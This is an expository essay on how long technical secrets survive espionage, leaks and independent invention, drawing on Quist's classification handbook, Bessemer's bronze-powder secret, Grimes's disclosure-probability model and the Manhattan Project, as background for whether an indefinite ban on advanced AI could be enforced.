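# How long technical secrets survive espionage, leaks and independent invention

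## What it means for a technical secret to last

A technical secret is knowledge of how to make or do something that its holder deliberately keeps from others who could use it. A warhead design, a cipher, a porcelain glaze and an unpublished method for training an AI model can all be technical secrets. A secrecy regime is the set of laws, rules, guards and habits that a holder uses to protect a body of such secrets. Governments run the largest regimes, mostly for weapons and codes, but craftsmen and firms had their own long before anyone classified documents.

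People who study how long secrets last have usually wanted to know how much of a head start secrecy gives over a competitor. Proposals for an indefinite ban on building AI beyond some level of capability raise the harder question of whether anyone has kept technical knowledge from others for generations. Inspectors can count chips and data centres, but a ban meant to last that long might also have to stop people from discovering certain methods, or from using them once discovered. The answer depends on the historical record and on how one defines a secret and its loss.

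### Lifetime and lead time

The lifetime of a secret is the time from when someone first holds the knowledge in secret to when a named outsider, or the public, has it in usable form. Information can stay officially classified after that lifetime has ended. *Security Classification of Information*, Arvin Quist's handbook for American officials, mentions nuclear information that had stayed classified for over forty years, but a foreign laboratory could have had the same knowledge for most of that time.

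Lead time is the period by which secrecy delays a rival beyond the ordinary spread of information. Quist's baseline, call it $B$, is the time the information would normally take to reach the rival if nobody had classified it. Four events can then end the delay: the rival discovers the thing independently ($T_{\text{ind}}$), someone on the inside gives it away by carelessness ($T_{\text{care}}$), someone gives it away on purpose ($T_{\text{del}}$), or the holder releases it ($T_{\text{auth}}$). Quist puts this in words. As a formula, with $T$ for the lifetime and $L$ for the lead time, it comes to

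$$T = \min(T_{\text{ind}},\, T_{\text{care}},\, T_{\text{del}},\, T_{\text{auth}}), \qquad L = T - B.$$

Suppose a rival would read about a new alloy in a journal after one year if it weren't kept secret, but instead gets the recipe from a spy after four. The secret's lifetime is four years, and the lead time is three. Better guards might hold off the spy until year twenty, but if the rival's own metallurgists would find the alloy in year five, the holder gains only one more year.

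Quist counts classification as a success if it "buys time", and he thinks a state generally cannot keep information from an adversary indefinitely. A few years is enough for many secrets, because the knowledge becomes obsolete. In *Secrecy in Three Acts*, the historian Peter Galison (2010) gives the example of wartime radar, where a set at the cutting edge in 1943 was obsolete and not worth protecting in 1944. Nuclear weapons are different, since even a crude bomb stays dangerous, and Galison traces a type of secret with no built-in expiry to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Knowledge of how to build a forbidden AI system would presumably need lasting protection too, because an old method would still produce the prohibited system, even though later progress might make the method look clumsy.

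### How a secret ends

Quist's "deliberate disclosure" covers two different events. Espionage is the deliberate acquisition of a secret for a rival, through an agent, a recruited insider or an intrusion into the holder's systems. A leak is a disclosure that a holder makes without a rival arranging it. It can be deliberate, as when an official talks to a newspaper, or careless. The distinction matters for defence because vetting and counter-intelligence work against spies but do much less to stop an engineer from talking too freely at a conference.

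Independent invention means reaching the same knowledge by one's own work, without access to the holder's. Guarding a secret cannot prevent this. According to the FAS handbook, nations tend to spend research money on the same promising technologies, and so may make similar discoveries at about the same time. Unlike the other ways a secret can end, authorised release involves no failure of the secrecy regime. The holder may decide that secrecy's drawbacks now outweigh its benefits.

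Secrets can also be lost through plain observation and through reverse engineering, which is working out how a thing is made by examining it. In an earlier chapter, FAS's *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?*, Quist tells classifiers not to bother classifying the outside view of a building, the destinations of its shipments, or the visible features of a weapon once troops have it in the field. How much reverse engineering reveals varies enormously by product. A rival who takes apart a machine may learn most of its design, while a powder or a chemical may show what it consists of but very little about the plant that made it.

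### Layers of a secret, and the people it is kept from

The secret of a technology is usually several pieces of knowledge that outsiders can learn at different times. The first is the fact that the thing can be done, which is an existence secret if the holder hides it. The second is the principle, the general idea of how it works. The third is the detailed recipe, which specifies dimensions, temperatures, materials and the order of the steps. The fourth is practised skill, or tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and which documents do not convey.

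Galison describes how Congress, in American nuclear law, put three layers of knowledge (scientific ideas, technological principles and device design) into one category, "restricted data", so that disclosing almost any of it became punishable. Equal legal protection does not make the layers equally hard to discover. A physicist without access to classified information may work out a principle from published theory but is much less likely to hit on the exact tolerances of a component. Each layer that becomes known also makes the next one easier to reach, because a rival who knows that something works will spend money on it that he would not have risked on a guess.

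Whether a secret has lasted also depends on who has learned it. Under the rules Quist sets out in the FAS handbook, information can stay classified after an unauthorised disclosure if the lapse was isolated and probably never reached the adversary, and officials may even be able to recall the documents. The US Department of Energy also refuses to confirm or deny statements about classified subjects in the open literature, since a comment could make speculation more credible. Several parties can share a secret and still keep it from everyone else. In 1960 the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany informally agreed to control information on separating isotopes by gas centrifuge, and the United States even reached agreements with the Soviet Union to keep some nuclear knowledge from countries without the bomb.

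For a state racing one enemy, a secret lasts until that enemy learns it, but under an indefinite ban, it must be kept from every group that would be willing and able to build the prohibited system.

The last distinction is between keeping new knowledge secret and withdrawing knowledge that is already out. Quist treats published information as beyond a government's control. The case is less clear when information has circulated inside the country without being published, and he advises asking experts how much of it foreigners have already learned. He also describes advanced microelectronics that firms had put into commercial products before the military selected them, so classification could do little to stop their spread. Nearly all the cited successes of secrecy involve knowledge that its holders guarded from early on. A ban on AI would start with a large published literature, so part of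 its task would be the harder one of withdrawing knowledge that is already out.

### Bessemer's bronze powder

Henry Bessemer (1813–1898), the English engineer who later became famous for cheap steel, made his first fortune from a secret about paint. Southwark Heritage's *Sir Henry Bessemer* dates the story's start to 1840, when his sister asked him to letter the cover of her portfolio of flower paintings. In his autobiography, Bessemer recalls buying "gold" powder for the job at seven shillings an ounce. An acid test showed that it contained no gold. It was powdered brass, sold at £5 12s. a pound and made from a raw material worth perhaps sixpence.

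Bronze powder came mainly from Nuremberg, where the makers kept their process strictly secret. Bessemer still found the principle in an old encyclopaedia at the British Museum. Workmen beat copper alloys into thin leaf, ground the leaf by hand with gum arabic, and washed the gum out. But he could not find in a library what he calls the "hundred-and-one little secrets of the trade", the alloys and colouring methods that had accumulated over generations.

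He did not try to steal them. He wanted to make the powder by steam power, and his first attempt, shaving particles off a spinning brass disc, produced a dull dust that nobody would have bought. About a year later he compared his dust with the German powder under a microscope. The German particles were flat flakes that lay down on a sticky surface and reflected light like a sheet of metal, whereas his were curled and rough and did not lie flat. This was a limited kind of reverse engineering, because he learned what shape the particles must have but had to work out for himself how to produce it by machine. His eventual plant cut solid brass into needle-like filaments, flattened them between polished iron rollers, polished the flakes by letting them fall on one another, sorted them by size in a gentle current of air, and coloured them with heat.

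Bessemer decided against a patent because anyone could have read the specification for sixpence, set up the machines abroad and smuggled the powder into England. No inspector could have shown from the powder which machinery had made it. That also made secrecy practical, because customers could study the powder as long as they liked without learning about the filaments and rollers.

Bessemer guarded against possible leaks more or less one at a time. To remove the risk of bribery, he hired his wife's three brothers at high salaries, and he made the machines largely automatic so that three men could do the work of seventy or eighty. He drew every part himself and had the pieces made in Manchester, Glasgow, Liverpool and London, sometimes mixing parts of several machines on one sheet, so that no engineer could guess what they were for. The factory, behind a house in St Pancras, had one outside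 door and no windows beyond the entrance hall; light came through double skylights. A wall separated the engine-driver from the machinery he drove. Each machine stood inside a case in its own locked room. By Bessemer's account, only five people entered the building in about twenty years, and he kept out his own sons until they were grown.

None of this hid the fact that Bessemer had found a cheaper way. The first importer to see a sample noticed that it looked slightly unusual and tried to find out more. Later a deputation from the trade asked how he could sell so cheaply without a loss. A visitor from Bavaria then watched the house from a pub window and offered the engine-driver money for the name of whoever had built the machines. Bessemer, posing as a "Mr. Henry", met the man and sent him home with a description of a mill that Bessemer knew could not work.

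Accounts differ on how long Bessemer's secret lasted. His autobiography gives about thirty-five years in one passage and more than forty in a footnote. Grace's Guide's *Henry Bessemer* reprints two 1898 obituaries, one of which gives forty years, while the other says only that the business prospered for more than twenty. In *Sir Henry's Secret Pot of Gold*, the chemist Klaus Roth gives over thirty-five years and says this was longer than any patent would have protected it, but he relies heavily on the autobiography.

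From 1866, anyone could read an idea very close to the core of Bessemer's method in an American patent, roughly a decade before his thirty-five years were up. Leopold Brandeis had taken out an earlier patent in New York in September 1851, *Improvement in processes of making bronze-powders*, which described a way of breaking sheet metal down to powder between steel rollers. It also set out, step by step, the hand process that he said the makers of Nuremberg and neighbouring Fürth had kept secret for a hundred and fifty years. His patent of April 1866, which Google Patents lists as *Improvement in the manufacture of bronze-powder*, claimed the principle of making the powder directly from a solid casting, by taking shavings off it with a lathe or similar tool and flattening them between polished rollers. The patent does not mention Bessemer, and it is unclear whether Brandeis had heard something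 of the St Pancras works or had the idea independently.

| Layer | Bavarian hand process | Bessemer's machine process |
|---|---|---|
| That it can be done | Never secret: shops sold the powder | Rivals inferred a cheaper method from his prices |
| Principle | In an encyclopaedia by about 1840 | In Brandeis's patent of 1866, at least in large part |
| Detailed recipe | Brandeis printed the main steps in 1851 | Bessemer described the machines in his autobiography, published in 1905 |
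| Practised skill | With the metal-beaters | Partly built into the machines, the rest with three brothers-in-law |

Bessemer's claim holds if it means that nobody got into the factory and took the plans, but it looks doubtful if it means that nobody else had the method. Others can have the method for years while the plans stay secret, and the holder may not suffer much, since a rival with only the basic idea still has to build the machines, match the colours and win customers. By Bessemer's own reckoning, the public paid excessive prices for twenty-one years longer than a fourteen-year patent would have allowed, and in all that time no outsider improved the machines. The Bavarians lost their advantage to Bessemer, who never learned their trade secrets and didn't need them.

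### Why the record is biased in both directions

Secrets look shorter-lived than they are because the ones that were never lost may leave no trace. The bronze powder story survives because Bessemer grew rich on it and wrote it down in old age, with evident pleasure. Many secrets have no such record, and his work on nickel steel could easily have had none. According to an obituary in Grace's Guide, he recorded experiments with the alloy in his notebooks in December 1858 and, after a discouraging response from the War Minister, never patented the idea. By the time photographs of the pages appeared in a journal in 1895, others had discovered the alloy independently. This was neglected work more than a guarded secret, but if he had burned the notebooks, no historian could count it as either.

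Famous cases make secrets seem to last longer than they do. People retell the story of the locked factory because it is unusual, but few record the ordinary workshop method that a foreman took to a competitor within a year. Thefts can also go unnoticed. Quist, in the FAS handbook, estimates the risk of espionage from the number of Americans known to have passed secrets to an adversary, and he says the figure may be only a lower limit. A holder who doesn't know that a secret has been stolen will go on describing it as safe, and historians who rely on the holder's papers will repeat the claim.

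There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Documented cases can show that a particular secret lasted thirty or fifty years under particular conditions, but not what share of secrets last that long, because nobody has a list of all the secrets people have tried to keep.

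## How the risk of disclosure grows with people and years

At the request of the Pentagon's research director, a task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, estimated how long classified information was likely to stay unknown to potential enemies. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired the group, and its nine members included Edward Teller, who had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb. They wrote that "one may guess" at an average of perhaps five years for tightly controlled information, and advised against relying on more than one year for vital information.

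The same document's summary gives a harsher version, that classified information is unlikely to stay secret for five years. Quist quotes that version in the FAS handbook. The two are not equivalent, because if nine secrets each last one year and a tenth lasts forty-one, the average is five years even though most of them don't last that long.

The task force based its estimate on judgment and had no dataset. It cited a few well-known cases, such as how quickly the Soviet Union learned of the wartime bomb project, and acknowledged that it had been short of time and staff. It also had a policy to argue for. Its members thought the Pentagon could cut the volume of classified technical information by perhaps 90 percent, and some would have liked complete openness, but they still wanted to protect detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques. They thought nobody had ever managed to hide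 "truly important discoveries". Both of their examples (that an atomic bomb can work, and that hypersonic flight is possible) are existence secrets, but the five-year average covers these and technical details together.

Vannevar Bush, who chaired the military's Research and Development Board, had taken the opposite view in a 1948 speech to newspaper editors. Coolidge, Fechteler and colleagues (1956) attached the speech to their report on classified information for the Secretary of Defense. Bush said the claim that no secret lasts long "flies in the face of the facts". His main example was asdic, a way of detecting submarines with pulses. According to Bush, the United States had developed it over many years without a leak, and the Germans lost U-boats because they knew nothing about it. He offered no German evidence for this, and he claimed only that the secret had gained time for American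 shipyards. His other example was the atomic bomb, about which he said, "There was no leak." That may have been true of Germany and Japan, but spies had already passed the secret to the Soviet Union.

According to the FAS handbook, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, held that nobody could set a practical time limit on the life of classified information. This policy governed declassification and did not predict when a rival would learn the contents. John Foster, the research director whose question the task force had answered, told the Senate in 1974 that there could be "no magic formula" for how long to keep an item classified.

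### Counting people instead of years

Quist suspected that the number of people who know a secret tells more about its prospects than its age does. In an appendix to his handbook, *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, he starts with espionage. If each person with a security clearance has the same chance $k$ of deliberately giving the secret to an adversary, and $N$ people know it, then the chance that it gets out this way is

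$$P = k \times N.$$

He estimates from publicly reported cases that $k$ is about 1 in 100,000. A secret with 1,000 holders then has a 1% chance of reaching an adversary through a spy, and one with 10,000 holders has a 10% chance. These figures use a linear approximation that works while $P$ is small. At 100,000 holders it gives 100%, whereas the exact expression, $1-(1-k)^N$, gives 63%.

Quist warns that his constants may be wrong by a factor of ten, so the risk of disclosure with 1,000 holders could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. He also leaves out leaks to the press. If every leak in Washington counted as a deliberate disclosure, he says, $k$ might be 1 in 10,000 or even 1 in 1,000. He gives $k$ as a chance per person with no time period, so converting it to a yearly rate would require knowing how long the average holder has access.

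Estimating the risk of careless disclosure takes more factors, because several things must go wrong in turn. Someone includes a secret in a message meant to be harmless, the official who reviews it misses the slip, a copy reaches an outsider, and the outsider passes it to an adversary. Quist multiplies the chances of these steps by the number of people, messages and copies. He estimates that two successive reviewers miss only about one slip in 100,000 in written work, but nobody reviews what colleagues say in a canteen or an airport lounge.

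The number of possible conversations grows faster than the number of people. Among $N$ people there are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so ten times as many holders make roughly a hundred times as many pairs. One group of 1,000 contains 499,500 pairs, ten separate groups of 100 contain 49,500 in total, and a hundred groups of ten contain 4,500. Quist sees this reduction as an extra benefit of the strict compartments that General Leslie Groves imposed on the wartime bomb project to limit what any one spy could learn. The growth levels off in big organisations because nobody on a project of 10,000 talks to all the others, and Quist suggests treating the effective group as no larger than about a hundred.

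He concludes that overheard talk may well be the main way secrets get out, but his ranges also allow the opposite. If each pair among 100 people has one conversation a year in an insecure place, his highest values for the chance of a slip being overheard and passed on give a risk of about 5% a year. That is far above the 0.1% that his formula gives for a spy among the same hundred people. His lowest values give a risk of about five in a billion. Coolidge and colleagues, who had spoken to some fifty officials, journalists and others, did not think loose talk at social gatherings was a serious problem. They worried more about senior people who leaked on purpose to help their own branch of the armed forces.

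### A yearly rate from three scandals

Quist thought that officials might review a secret for declassification once it reached a certain number of person-years, meaning the number of holders multiplied by the years they have held it. A model by David Robert Grimes, then at the University of Oxford, comes close to assigning a risk of disclosure to each person-year. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), Grimes used it to examine whether a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could have stayed hidden, given how many people would have had to keep quiet.

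Suppose each holder has a chance $p$ per year of letting the secret out, by intention or accident. The chance that one person keeps it for a year is $1-p$. If people behave independently, the chance that all $N$ of them keep it is $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that at least one does not is

$$h = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

This is the hazard rate, the chance per year that a secret still intact will get out. To find the chance $F$ that it has got out by year $t$, add up the hazard over all the years so far and put the total into an exponential:

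$$F(t) = 1-\exp\left(-\int_0^t h(s)\,ds\right).$$

The formula is exponential because a secret that survives a long period must survive every short interval within it, and the chances of surviving each interval multiply. If the number of holders stays constant, the integral is $h \times t$. When $pN$ is small, $h$ is almost equal to $pN$, so for a given $p$ the risk depends only on the number of person-years. A thousand people keeping a secret for fifty years run about the same risk as ten thousand keeping it for five.

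Grimes estimated $p$ from three scandals. One was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency, which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis until Peter Buxtun exposed it in 1972. The last was unsound forensic work at the FBI laboratory, which the chemist Frederic Whitehurst brought to light. For each he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the story broke, and solved for $p$:

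$$p = 1-\left(1-\frac{\ln 2}{t}\right)^{1/N}.$$

The estimate for PRISM uses 30,000 people and six years, which gives a probability of disclosure of $4.09 \times 10^{-6}$, or about four in a million, per person per year. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people and 25 years, gives almost the same figure. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gives $2.45 \times 10^{-4}$, about sixty times as much.

Much of that sixtyfold gap depends on whom Grimes counted. The 30,000 is the agency's whole staff, most of whom, he acknowledges, presumably knew nothing about PRISM. If 1,000 of them knew, the PRISM rate rises thirtyfold, to half the FBI figure. The gap also depends on the starting date. He counted the FBI case from 1992, when Whitehurst was writing to his superiors. Counting from 1932, when the laboratory opened, would cut the FBI rate by a factor of about ten. He deliberately chose large numbers to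 give the conspirators every advantage, and he used the lowest rate for his main results.

The table applies his formula to secrets with a constant number of holders.

| Holders | Low rate, 10 years | Low rate, 50 years | High rate, 10 years | High rate, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% | 2% | 21% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 18% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 33% | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

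A thousand people would probably keep a secret for half a century at the low rate, but only for a few years at the high rate. The task force's average of five years corresponds to a constant hazard of about 20% a year, which in this model means roughly 900 holders at the high rate or 55,000 at the low one. Both are believable sizes for a weapons programme, so the model can't really confirm or refute the task force's guess. The task force also counted losses to independent discovery, which Grimes leaves out.

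Grimes's formula has a small flaw that affects very large groups. It uses a probability, which cannot exceed one, where it needs a rate. As a result, it gives a secret at least a 5% chance of surviving three years, however many people know it. For a faked moon landing known to 411,000 NASA employees, the formula takes 3.7 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure, whereas multiplying the yearly chances of secrecy directly gives about 1.8 years. For 10,000 holders at the low rate, the two methods differ by less than one percentage point.

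### The error over dying conspirators

The 2016 paper contained a worse mistake. Its first equation multiplied the current year's hazard by the number of years elapsed, which is correct only if the hazard never changes. A changing hazard has to be integrated over time, but Grimes used the equation for groups that shrink as their members die or leave. In one of his examples, 5,000 conspirators, each with a leak rate of five in a million a year, halve in number every ten years. The calculated chance that the secret had got out rose to 12% after fourteen years and then fell. A cumulative chance cannot fall, because a secret stays out once it has been disclosed.

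The magazine Little Atoms explained that the curve's value at ten years, when 2,500 conspirators remained, was wrongly the value for a group that had numbered 2,500 from the start. The economist Richard Tol complained in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) that statisticians had had models with hazards that change over time since 1972. Grimes's *Correction* (2016), dated 1 March, added the integral within five weeks of publication, and Grimes (2021), *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, built on the corrected version. With the integral, the chance of disclosure in the example reaches about 20% after fourteen years and levels off near 30%.

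According to Little Atoms, the error did little harm to the paper's conclusions because the large conspiracies in it would collapse before many members died. Changes in the number of holders matter much more for technical secrets that last for decades. Conspirators hiding a single past act can die without telling anyone else, but a state that wants to keep using a technique must teach it to new people, and those who leave still know it. If a laboratory with 1,000 staff replaces 100 of them every year, and people live for forty years after joining, the number of living holders eventually settles at 4,000. From then on, the risk of disclosure over fifty years at the low rate is about 56%, not the 18% calculated from current staff alone.

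### From scandals to recipes

All three of Grimes's cases are secrets that came out, so his rates could be too high. Grimes accepts this possibility but thinks his generous estimates of how many people knew each secret more than make up for it. However, those estimates correct the rates only for the three chosen cases, not for the conspiracies that succeeded. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, a philosophical critique, points out that the number of successful conspiracies is difficult to know. Hidden flaws in software offer something closer to proper survival data, since researchers can follow a whole collection of them.

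Motive may also matter. Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst all objected to what their institutions were doing. An engineer who knows the right temperature for a furnace has no such reason to go to the press, which suggests a lower rate of disclosure for technical secrets. But a rival may pay the engineer well, and the model doesn't include rivals. Quist notes that most of the spies identified in the years before he wrote became spies only after they gained access to classified information, so a clean background when hired was limited protection. It isn't clear whether the lack of a reason to protest lowers the rate more than payment from rivals raises it.

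The assumption that people leak independently of one another is convenient but hardly realistic. Colleagues share grievances, and an intruder who copies the files gets the secret however many people know it. Each person's chance of leaking may also change with the size of the group. According to a source that Quist cites, when an agency asked the US Department of Justice to investigate a leak, the department often began by asking how many people had had access. If several hundred had, it would probably not investigate. A leaker in a large programme therefore runs less risk of being investigated than one in a small programme.

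Secrecy regimes also differ in quality, which affects long forecasts. Suppose a secret with 1,000 holders is equally likely to face the low rate or the high rate, and nobody knows which. Its chance of lasting fifty years is then about 41%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the rate is low. Averaging the two rates before running the model gives only 0.3%. So a fair number of secrets can last a very long time even if the average rate of loss is high. A secret that has already lasted thirty years is also more likely to survive the coming years than a new one, because it is probably well kept. Grimes's model cannot represent this because, with a constant number of holders, its risk for next year is the same whatever has happened so far.

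Grimes treats a secret as lost after one leak. That is reasonable for a scandal, since a single credible witness can reveal it, although someone still has to listen, and the FBI ignored several hundred letters from Whitehurst. A technical process is harder to give away. In the favourable case that the FAS handbook describes, leaks come in small fragments, far apart in time and place, and some are inaccurate. If a rival needed three separate leaks to piece a process together, the chance of losing the secret within ten years, with 1,000 holders at the high rate, would drop from 89% to 37%.

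For technical secrets, the most important thing Grimes's model leaves out is discovery by outsiders. Grimes mentions it in 2021 but excludes it because it would only make his conspiracies fail sooner. Bessemer's method for making bronze powder was known to five insiders over thirty-five years. Even at the high rate, the chance of a leak was about 4%, and as far as anyone knows, none of them leaked it. But Brandeis independently patented much the same idea in America.

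The model can also include outsiders. If rivals have a yearly chance $r$ of discovering the secret independently, the total hazard is $h + r$. With $r$ at 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the secret has a 92% chance of being out after fifty years even if no insider ever talks. Cutting the number of holders from 1,000 to 100 at the low rate would then lower the fifty-year risk only from 93% to 92%. A ban meant to last a century would need both $h$ and $r$ to be small.

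## The atomic bomb: censorship, espionage and the years they changed

Spies worked among the makers of the first atomic bomb, and physicists in other countries were independently asking the same questions. Historians can tell when most of the secrets leaked and to whom, so they can study the layers of a secret more closely here than in almost any other case.

In December 1938, Otto Hahn, Fritz Strassmann, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch discovered fission, in which a neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. In early 1939 nobody knew whether fission released enough neutrons for this.

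### Szilard's campaign against publication

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart uses private papers and interviews to reconstruct how Szilard tried to keep knowledge of them from the dictatorships. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He also took out a patent and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. His colleagues suspected he was after money and thought his chain reaction unworkable. They were right that the mechanisms he had in mind at the time would not work.

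When news of fission reached New York, Szilard raised the matter with Enrico Fermi of Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might soon send a cable proposing a halt to publication. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and didn't mention secrecy. Joliot's team had good reason to think that Fermi would publish first if they waited.

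In March, the French and Columbia groups both found that fission releases neutrons. They were the only two doing that kind of experiment, so for a few weeks the secret depended on them. The French published their findings. At Columbia, Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with a majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers.

Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to the journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* cooperated. Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that anyone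 could hide important results from military experts.

Joliot refused. His team could hardly believe that everyone would obey a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringe of Columbia. If they held back and others published, they might lose the credit and with it the money for research on nuclear power. They expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. A muddled American press release had also led them to think the Washington group had already announced their discovery. They did not expect a bomb for many years, because physicists then thought one would need tons of natural uranium.

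On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. (The true figure is about 2.5.) The article helped to start official research in Britain and Germany by prompting a British physicist to warn his government and German scientists to write separately to two ministries. Weart thinks Szilard's campaign for secrecy very nearly succeeded. It is less clear how long secrecy would have delayed research, since Germans had helped to discover fission and could have counted the neutrons themselves.

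### Graphite, and the silence in the journals

A member of Joliot's team, quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*, remembered the months up to about September 1939 as "a kind of collaboration by publication" with Fermi. When war broke out, the French became secretive as well. Scientists in Britain and Germany also stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States continued. When Szilard asked the American government's uranium committee for help in the spring of 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

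Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it extremely small, so graphite, a common form of carbon, would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who had earlier thought secrecy hopeless, now sided with Szilard.

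In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step on the route from uranium to plutonium, an artificial element that can also fuel a bomb. They had not seen the connection. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who chaired a new subcommittee at the National Research Council, took the opportunity to write to journal editors. Under his plan, authors sent him their papers on fission, his committee passed the sensitive ones to a few people who needed them, and he expected to publish everything later with its original date. The dates would protect the authors' claims to priority, which had been one of Joliot's concerns. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. It had no legal powers, but France was collapsing, and physicists who would have refused six months earlier agreed.

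Weart argues that the hidden carbon figure may have mattered a great deal. German scientists made their own measurement later in 1940, wrongly concluded that graphite absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, a rare substance they never had enough of. Some historians of the German project doubt that one wrong number explains this choice. The physicist Wilhelm Hanle had pointed out that impurities were spoiling the graphite, and in their view army officials preferred heavy water because purer graphite looked too expensive. Germany also never made the investment a bomb required. According to the historian David Holloway in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), when the armaments minister Albert Speer asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what he needed, Heisenberg named so small a sum that Speer decided the physicists weren't serious. The missing figure may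 have kept Germany from building a working reactor, but it is less likely to have kept Germany from building a bomb.

The censorship could itself reveal that a bomb project existed, and Breit could do little about that. According to a review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear subjects had suddenly vanished from American journals. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. His letter may have made little difference, since Holloway connects Stalin's order to investigate a uranium bomb, signed that September, with intelligence about German work.

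### Spies in a project of more than 100,000 people

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, employed well over 100,000 people at its peak. Most of them worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, or at Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. General Groves kept information strictly compartmentalised, so plant operators knew little beyond their own jobs, and many learned from the news about Hiroshima what they had been making. The scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico, who designed the weapon, talked to each other much more freely, so a spy in the right office there could learn the whole design.

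The first big leak happened in London. In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains an explosive chain reaction. The British government's MAUD committee concluded in July 1941 that such a bomb could be built within a few years. Its report reached Moscow through the civil servant John Cairncross that October, the same month Vannevar Bush briefed President Roosevelt on it.

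Roosevelt told Bush to go ahead, but nobody in Moscow acted. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap because his British agents' information seemed too good. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had already reached a similar figure independently before the German invasion in June 1941. They had started from a paper on critical mass that Peierls had published after wondering whether he should.

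Soviet agents did badly in America at first. The historian John Earl Haynes told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that for several frustrating years the people Moscow hoped to recruit ignored or rebuffed them, and for a time most of what Moscow knew about the Manhattan Project came through Britain. This changed with Klaus Fuchs, a German communist and physicist who had fled to Britain. According to the New York Review of Books, he began spying when Germany invaded the Soviet Union. He went to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British delegation.

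Fuchs told the Soviets that plutonium would not work in the simpler of the two bomb designs, because its atoms split spontaneously too often. He also described implosion, the more complicated design, which the Americans tested in July 1945. The London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* prints his own list of what he gave away. The list includes ideas that Los Alamos had not yet settled on, so Moscow was learning about some of the work while it was under way. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Beria received a detailed plan of the bomb in October 1945.

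Theodore Hall, a nineteen-year-old physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, were also spying at Los Alamos. Historians identified a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, only some seventy years later (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Project*, 2019). Groves's men listened to telephone calls and read the mail, but they caught no spies at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, *Why spy?*, 2015).

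Four spies among a few thousand employees is a rate of roughly one in a thousand, about a hundred times Quist's estimate for Americans with security clearances. The Soviet Union was an ally at the time, and several of the spies came from communist circles, which helps explain the difference. Still, the difference suggests that a rate estimated from a quiet period can be far too low for a project that idealists care about.

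Groves's original purpose was to hide the project from Germany, and he may have done better at that. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found almost nothing published on the question. He points out that the lack of a German bomb is little proof that the secret held, since German intelligence could have had reports that nobody believed. Better evidence comes from Farm Hall, the English house where the British held captured German physicists and recorded their conversations. When Heisenberg heard the first BBC bulletin about Hiroshima, he thought some dilettante had made up the story, and he accepted it only after the nine o'clock news.

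### What Hiroshima and the Smyth Report gave away

On 6 August 1945 the United States revealed that an atomic bomb was possible. Six days later it released an official account by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth, which explained the science and the methods of production in general terms. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, observes that Smyth wrote much about the uranium bomb but little about the plutonium one, and counts the chemistry and machining of plutonium among the project's real secrets.

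Outsiders soon went beyond Smyth's report. That autumn, William Stephens and eight colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, who had never had access to the secrets, used it as the starting point for a series of seminars. They extrapolated wherever their knowledge allowed and compiled a dense technical volume within months (Physics Today, 2012). The government released more information between 1946 and 1948. According to Galison, officials declassified the properties of the elements up to actinium, number 89, and withheld those from thorium onwards, including uranium and plutonium.

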